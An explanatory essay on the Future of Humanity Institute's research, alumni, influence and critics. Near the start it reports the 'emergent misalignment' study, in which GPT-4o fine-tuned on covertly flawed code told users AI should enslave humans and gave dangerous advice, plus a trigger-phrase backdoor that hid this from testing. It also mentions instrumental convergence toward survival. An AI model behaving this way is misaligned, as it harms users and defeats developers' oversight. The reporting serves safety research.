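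Evans then studied whether language models give truthful answers. In 2021 he, Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they were better at imitating what people write, including the misconceptions. That year Evans also wrote a long paper, *Truthful AI*, with Owen Cotton-Barratt and others, including the research scholars Lukas Finnveden and Luca Righetti. *Truthful AI* proposed standards to keep AI systems from lying and institutions to enforce those standards. Evans later named his research group after the paper.

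The group's best-known result is "emergent misalignment", which Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported in February 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

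To find the cause, the researchers trained other copies of the model on different examples. Secure code did not have the effect, and neither did the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So it seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming a user who had not asked for flaws. One explanation is that the model learned to behave like the sort of character who would do that, and did so on other subjects too.

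In a further test, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a developer who did not know the phrase could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked partly because they brought out the behaviour. The rate was lower on a larger set of questions, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried. Other groups soon reproduced the effect, and OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed it. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026.

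### The governance team

Dafoe, a political scientist, set up FHI's AI governance team in 2017 and published a research agenda for the field in 2018. The team's reports covered current policy and more distant possibilities. Jeffrey Ding, for example, studied China's AI industry and argued that several common beliefs about its competition with the United States were wrong.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, with Leung, Dafoe and others, proposed the "windfall clause", the best known of the team's more speculative proposals. Under the clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. A company might agree because the promise would cost it almost nothing unless it succeeded on a scale that no company ever has. But a company that rich would have a strong reason to escape the promise, and perhaps the power to do so,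 so O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted it to be a binding contract.

The team left Oxford in 2021 and became GovAI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. It kept its staff, research programme and name, so the work continued without FHI. Dafoe moved to DeepMind the same year, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been on the team since its launch, later became GovAI's director.

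Leung has had the most senior government career of FHI's former researchers. After working on governance at OpenAI, she became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Before joining the government, she co-wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how the UK could prepare for extreme risks.

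Markus Anderljung, a member of the governance team who also co-wrote *Future Proof*, was seconded to the UK's Cabinet Office and then returned to GovAI. Sandberg mentions several other junior researchers who did similar temporary work in government but does not name them. He also lists eight staff members whom the UK parliament invited to speak, including Bostrom, Dafoe and the research scholar Cassidy Nelson. An invitation to speak is much easier to get than a government job, so it is not enough to count them among FHI's alumni in government.

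### The Cambridge centre

Ó hÉigeartaigh moved first, to the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. They had the standing to attract support, but they needed someone to turn their plan into an organisation with staff and grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had done similar work at FHI, became the centre's founding executive director and for a time travelled between Oxford and Cambridge. Sandberg called him "instrumental in making it real".

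The centre had its own founders and its own university, so it was not a branch of FHI as GovAI had been. Sandberg described the two as sibling institutes that took different approaches to similar questions. They worked together on the malicious-use report and on *Intelligence Rising*, a game about how governments and companies might handle advanced AI, which Avin developed at an event at FHI in 2019. The centre continued after FHI closed.

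## Whether FHI's influence was as large as claimed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and its admirers say its influence was large. In its closing statement, the institute wrote that it had "inspired the emergence of a vibrant ecosystem of organizations", and that AI companies and government agencies now work on topics that once barely survived at the edge of a philosophy department. Sandberg wrote that many concepts invented at FHI have become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. Ough credited the institute with "a generation of researchers and leaders" in companies, think tanks and government.

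Sandberg, Ough and FHI's closing statement are not neutral sources. Sandberg spent 18 years at FHI, and Ough wrote for *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. But their claims are more careful than FHI's reputation might suggest. The closing statement claims only that FHI was "involved in the germination" of ideas such as AI alignment and effective altruism, which could be true even if its part was minor. Sandberg conceded that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that people in its wider network often did "the lion's share of field building".

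The claim that FHI had a large influence combines four claims: that its ideas spread, that its people reached important posts, that it led to new institutions, and that it changed policy. Each could be true without the others. For example, a bestseller is good evidence that ideas spread but almost no evidence that policy changed.

### Ideas

Some ideas people associate with FHI are older than the institute. Bostrom published his papers on existential risk and astronomical waste in 2002 and 2003, yet Sandberg lists both concepts among FHI's inventions. FHI has a better claim to the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described in 2016. As an illustration, suppose ten careful, well-meaning laboratories each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous result is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or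 about 40%.

FHI also shares the credit for the early work on AI risk. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, concentrates on Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in its account of the 2000s. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to work on advanced AI in 2000, five years before FHI opened. Sandberg wrote that FHI "formalized" discussions that people worried about AI were already having. These included discussions of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving.

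*Superintelligence* is the best evidence that FHI reached powerful people. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Musk soon donated money for AI safety research, and Ough describes his donation as the first major funding for such work. In 2015, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI that December.

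The timing suggests that *Superintelligence* mattered, but people also praise books they already agree with. Showing that it changed a founder's mind would require knowing what he believed and planned before he read it. The book cannot be the reason DeepMind was founded, because Demis Hassabis had already co-founded the company when he spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. FHI circulated an early manuscript of the book there, so the institute had contact with at least one founder well before publication.

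The evidence is better for people who went into the field. In late 2020 Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were interested in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Rose asked them what had most increased the good they expected to do, and had them rate 34 organisations, authors and groups. FHI and Bostrom's writings both ranked near the top on several measures, alongside the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. No single influence got more than 10% of the points.

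Rose's team invited people they or their advisers already considered promising, and some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. Rose warned that the answers were mainly "data about success stories". The survey missed people who had been put off by FHI's ideas or had never heard of them. So it shows that FHI mattered to a small, well-connected group, mostly between 2015 and 2018.

The ideas have spread less far among AI experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed experts and found that many highly skilled ones had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. This may be because learning the concepts makes people worry, or because only worried people bother to learn them. Earlier research found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material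 by others in their field to philosophical material. A long book by a philosopher was therefore unlikely to persuade them, however well it worked on entrepreneurs.

### People

A list of famous alumni means little without the total number of alumni. Six prominent careers would be 10% of 60 alumni but only 2% of 300 (both totals are invented). Sandberg gives FHI's peak size, about 40 staff, but not the number of people who passed through in 19 years. Judging FHI's influence would also require knowing how often similar people succeed after working elsewhere.

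FHI's influence on the careers of its best-known alumni also varied greatly. Ough correctly writes that Leike helped create the standard method of training language models on human feedback "after a period at FHI", but that period lasted only six months, and he developed the method later with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI. FHI can claim much more credit for the career of Evans, who spent years there.

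A short stay can still matter if someone meets the right person. When Rose looked at respondents' few largest influences, about 30% of the credit went to people they had dealt with directly and about 40% to organisations. But if a stay mattered because of a colleague, a good part of the credit belongs to that colleague, who might have given the same advice elsewhere.

For the research scholars, the main difficulty is the selection effect: a good outcome may reflect who FHI picked rather than what it did for them. FHI chose its first 19 scholars from about 400 applications, and many would have done well anyway. Suppose a scholar who now has an excellent career had a 60% chance of the same career without the programme. The programme can then claim the other 40% of it. For ten such scholars, the answer depends heavily on the guess:

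| Invented chance of the same career without the programme | Careers the programme can claim, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

An admirer of the programme could easily guess 30% and a sceptic 90%, even if they agreed on every fact in the scholars' CVs.

Even 40% is generous, because the table counts only scholars who succeeded. Suppose that eight in ten scholars reach such careers and six of the ten would have done so anyway. If the programme kept nobody from such a career, two of the eight succeeded because of it, so it deserves 25% of the credit for each success.

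If a scholar needed both FHI's training and Open Philanthropy's money, each organisation can truthfully say that the career would not have happened without it, but adding their claims together would count one career twice. And if someone almost as good would otherwise have had the scholar's job, the world gained only the difference between their work.

FHI could have removed some of the guesswork about the programme's effect by recording how its selectors ranked the people they interviewed, then following the careers of those who narrowly got or missed a place. Applicants near the cut-off are often very similar, so later differences between the two groups would owe more to the programme and less to talent. Neither Rose's survey nor FHI's own review of its summer fellowship made such a comparison.

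The programme was probably too small to give a clear answer on its own. If, for example, 12 of the 19 scholars were doing important work five years later, compared with 8 of 19 applicants who narrowly missed selection, the gap would be 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way. That would be consistent with a very large benefit or with none, so several programmes would have to pool their results.

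### Institutions

FHI's record as a founder is easier to check, because one can ask who started an organisation and who ran it.

| Organisation | FHI's part | Others' part |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Began as an FHI team | Became independent in 2021 |
| LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI | FHI helped start the blog it grew from, Overcoming Bias, in 2006 | Yudkowsky founded the forum |
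| Global Priorities Project | Ran it jointly | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| AI Objectives Institute | Sandberg helped start it | Peter Eckersley, an FHI research associate, was the other founder |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Its administrator became the founding director | Three founders at Cambridge |
| ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster | Sandberg joined the board | Its own researchers |

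GovAI is the clearest success, because FHI hired its leader and housed it for four years. A seat on ALLFED's board is much weaker evidence of influence, since it is useful help but does not make ALLFED an offshoot of FHI.

The growth of the whole field is harder to attribute because one funder paid for so much of it. Open Philanthropy supported FHI, funded the creation of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (the Washington think tank that hired the research scholar Ashwin Acharya), and later backed Brundage's auditing institute. It therefore helped pay for both the training and the jobs, and may have caused growth that could be mistaken for FHI's influence.

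FHI's ideas may have helped persuade the funder, in which case FHI deserves some credit for the money too. It is also hard to separate FHI's influence from that of effective altruism. Toby Ord was a senior researcher at FHI and a leading founder of the movement. According to Sandberg, FHI gave effective altruists the idea of existential risk, and they influenced how FHI chose its research topics.

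### Policy

FHI's evidence of policy influence mostly shows that its researchers had access to policymakers. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Ord advised the Secretary-General's staff on future generations and the risks they face, and in 2020 he wrote about existential risk for the UN's *Human Development Report*. A year later Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, in a speech to the General Assembly.

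In 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. Ord's advice might have encouraged this, but UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had already adopted a declaration on duties to future generations in 1997, when Bostrom was still a student.

The 2021 report *Future Proof* was aimed more directly at a government. It had 11 authors, some of them from Cambridge, and was published by a separate organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. As evidence of its effect, Sandberg says that the Paymaster General, a British minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. He does not name any recommendation that the government adopted. He also points out that the pandemic had made decision-makers pay far more attention to global risks, so the government had good reason to review its plans in 2021 regardless of FHI's work.

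The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which worked on similar questions in the British parliament, was more modest about its influence. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) examined the group, which had recruited 75 parliamentarians and successfully lobbied the House of Lords for a committee on how the UK plans for risks. The group still reported that it had "not yet caused any actual changes to UK government policy". By that standard, a quotation and a favourable mention would not count as policy changes either. FHI's best claim to an effect on policy is probably through former staff such as Jade Leung, who now have authority of their own.

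### An outside evaluation

Sempere also tried to evaluate FHI itself. He listed the questions one would have to answer to estimate an organisation's effect, then answered as many as he could from public information. He put FHI in an appendix of evaluations he was less sure about, and wrote that the entry arguably "shouldn't exist", because FHI was too large to assess in a short time. He relied mostly on FHI's status, which can last for years after an institute's best work and which he called a lagging indicator of its impact.

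He had begun with a strong belief that FHI's people did thoughtful work, and browsing their publications hardly changed his mind. He thought that each team needed a separate evaluation and that the governance team's work seemed especially valuable. He asked whether FHI was causing any change in policy but did not answer the question. He guessed that research associates and affiliates multiplied FHI's impact by between 1.05 and 1.5, but he did not estimate the impact itself.

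Sempere guessed that the Research Scholars Programme worked much like grants to individual researchers, with the added advantage of Oxford's prestige. If employers were impressed mainly by the university's name, the programme did help its scholars, but a copy of it at an unknown institute would help scholars there much less.

Sempere's evaluation was independent of FHI, but the people he thanked for comments included Ozzie Gooen, a former FHI research scholar. Sempere warned readers not to use the evaluations for real decisions, and reported that two similar posts of his had contained significant mistakes.

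Better evaluations are lacking partly because they are unrewarding to write. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) put that question to other effective altruists. A writer known as Larks, who had reviewed AI safety organisations every year, replied that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. FHI made evaluation harder by publishing no regular annual review. Its funders could have required one as a condition of their grants.

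### Critics who think the influence was harmful

Some critics accept that FHI was influential and wish it had not been, partly because of its concern with the far future. The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed in Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, objects to longtermism and thinks its supporters overestimate existential risk. He also discusses population, which matters because Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument depends on the vast number of people who might live if humanity settles the stars. If the population instead levels off or shrinks, the same reasoning makes preventing extinction far less valuable and weakens the case for putting it ahead of relieving present suffering.

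FHI's researchers knew that very large numbers can distort an argument. Bostrom's 2009 paper "Pascal's mugging" describes an unarmed mugger who promises a stranger an enormous reward for his wallet. If the reward is big enough, even a minute chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify paying. But much of FHI's work does not depend on such numbers. An engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system would kill people who are alive now, which is reason enough to study how to prevent it.

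Émile Torres, a former longtermist, found a 1996 email in which Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in describing how others would hear that statement. In his apology, Bostrom repudiated the email but said that whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism. An FHI alumnus told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

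The university's investigation cleared Bostrom of holding racist views, but it did not settle the argument about longtermism. Critics can also point to FHI's published research on choosing embryos for intelligence. Defenders can reply that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on improving anyone's genes, and that FHI had largely moved on from enhancement by the early 2010s. Bostrom's email seriously damaged FHI's reputation, but it is poor evidence about the motives of the many people who came to care about existential risk for other reasons.

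The third criticism is that FHI helped to speed up the technology it feared. If *Superintelligence* made Musk and Altman cautious, it may also have convinced them that superintelligent AI was possible and that they should be the ones to build it. Some safety research also speeds up AI development. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models better at following instructions and therefore much easier to sell.

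### Whether safety researchers should work at AI companies

This last criticism applies to any FHI alumnus who joined an AI company. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) had explained the opposite choice. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research on the likely effects of advanced AI, was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude.

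Carlsmith put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. But he also thought that other companies would continue if Anthropic stopped, and that a leading company could do things outsiders cannot, such as showing competitors how to test for danger or releasing credible evidence of it. He concluded that Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be.

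He also argued that a person can do good inside a harmful company. As with the scholars' careers, this depends on who would otherwise take the job. A safety researcher changes little by joining if someone equally careful would take the job, but could matter a great deal if the alternative is someone careless or nobody. Even a senior researcher may have little control over the company, though, as Leike's resignation from OpenAI suggests.

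Carlsmith took several other objections seriously. One was that Anthropic was already attracting so much of the field's talent that its mistakes could become everyone's, and he admitted that he was adding to the problem. He had negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Brundage had left OpenAI partly over limits on what he could publish. Carlsmith also thought colleagues might gradually change his views, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with them.

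In the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone with influence over safety should own shares that would lose value if he concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. An Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about such losses when he argued for costly precautions. Another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly so that he could give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and said he might give them up later.
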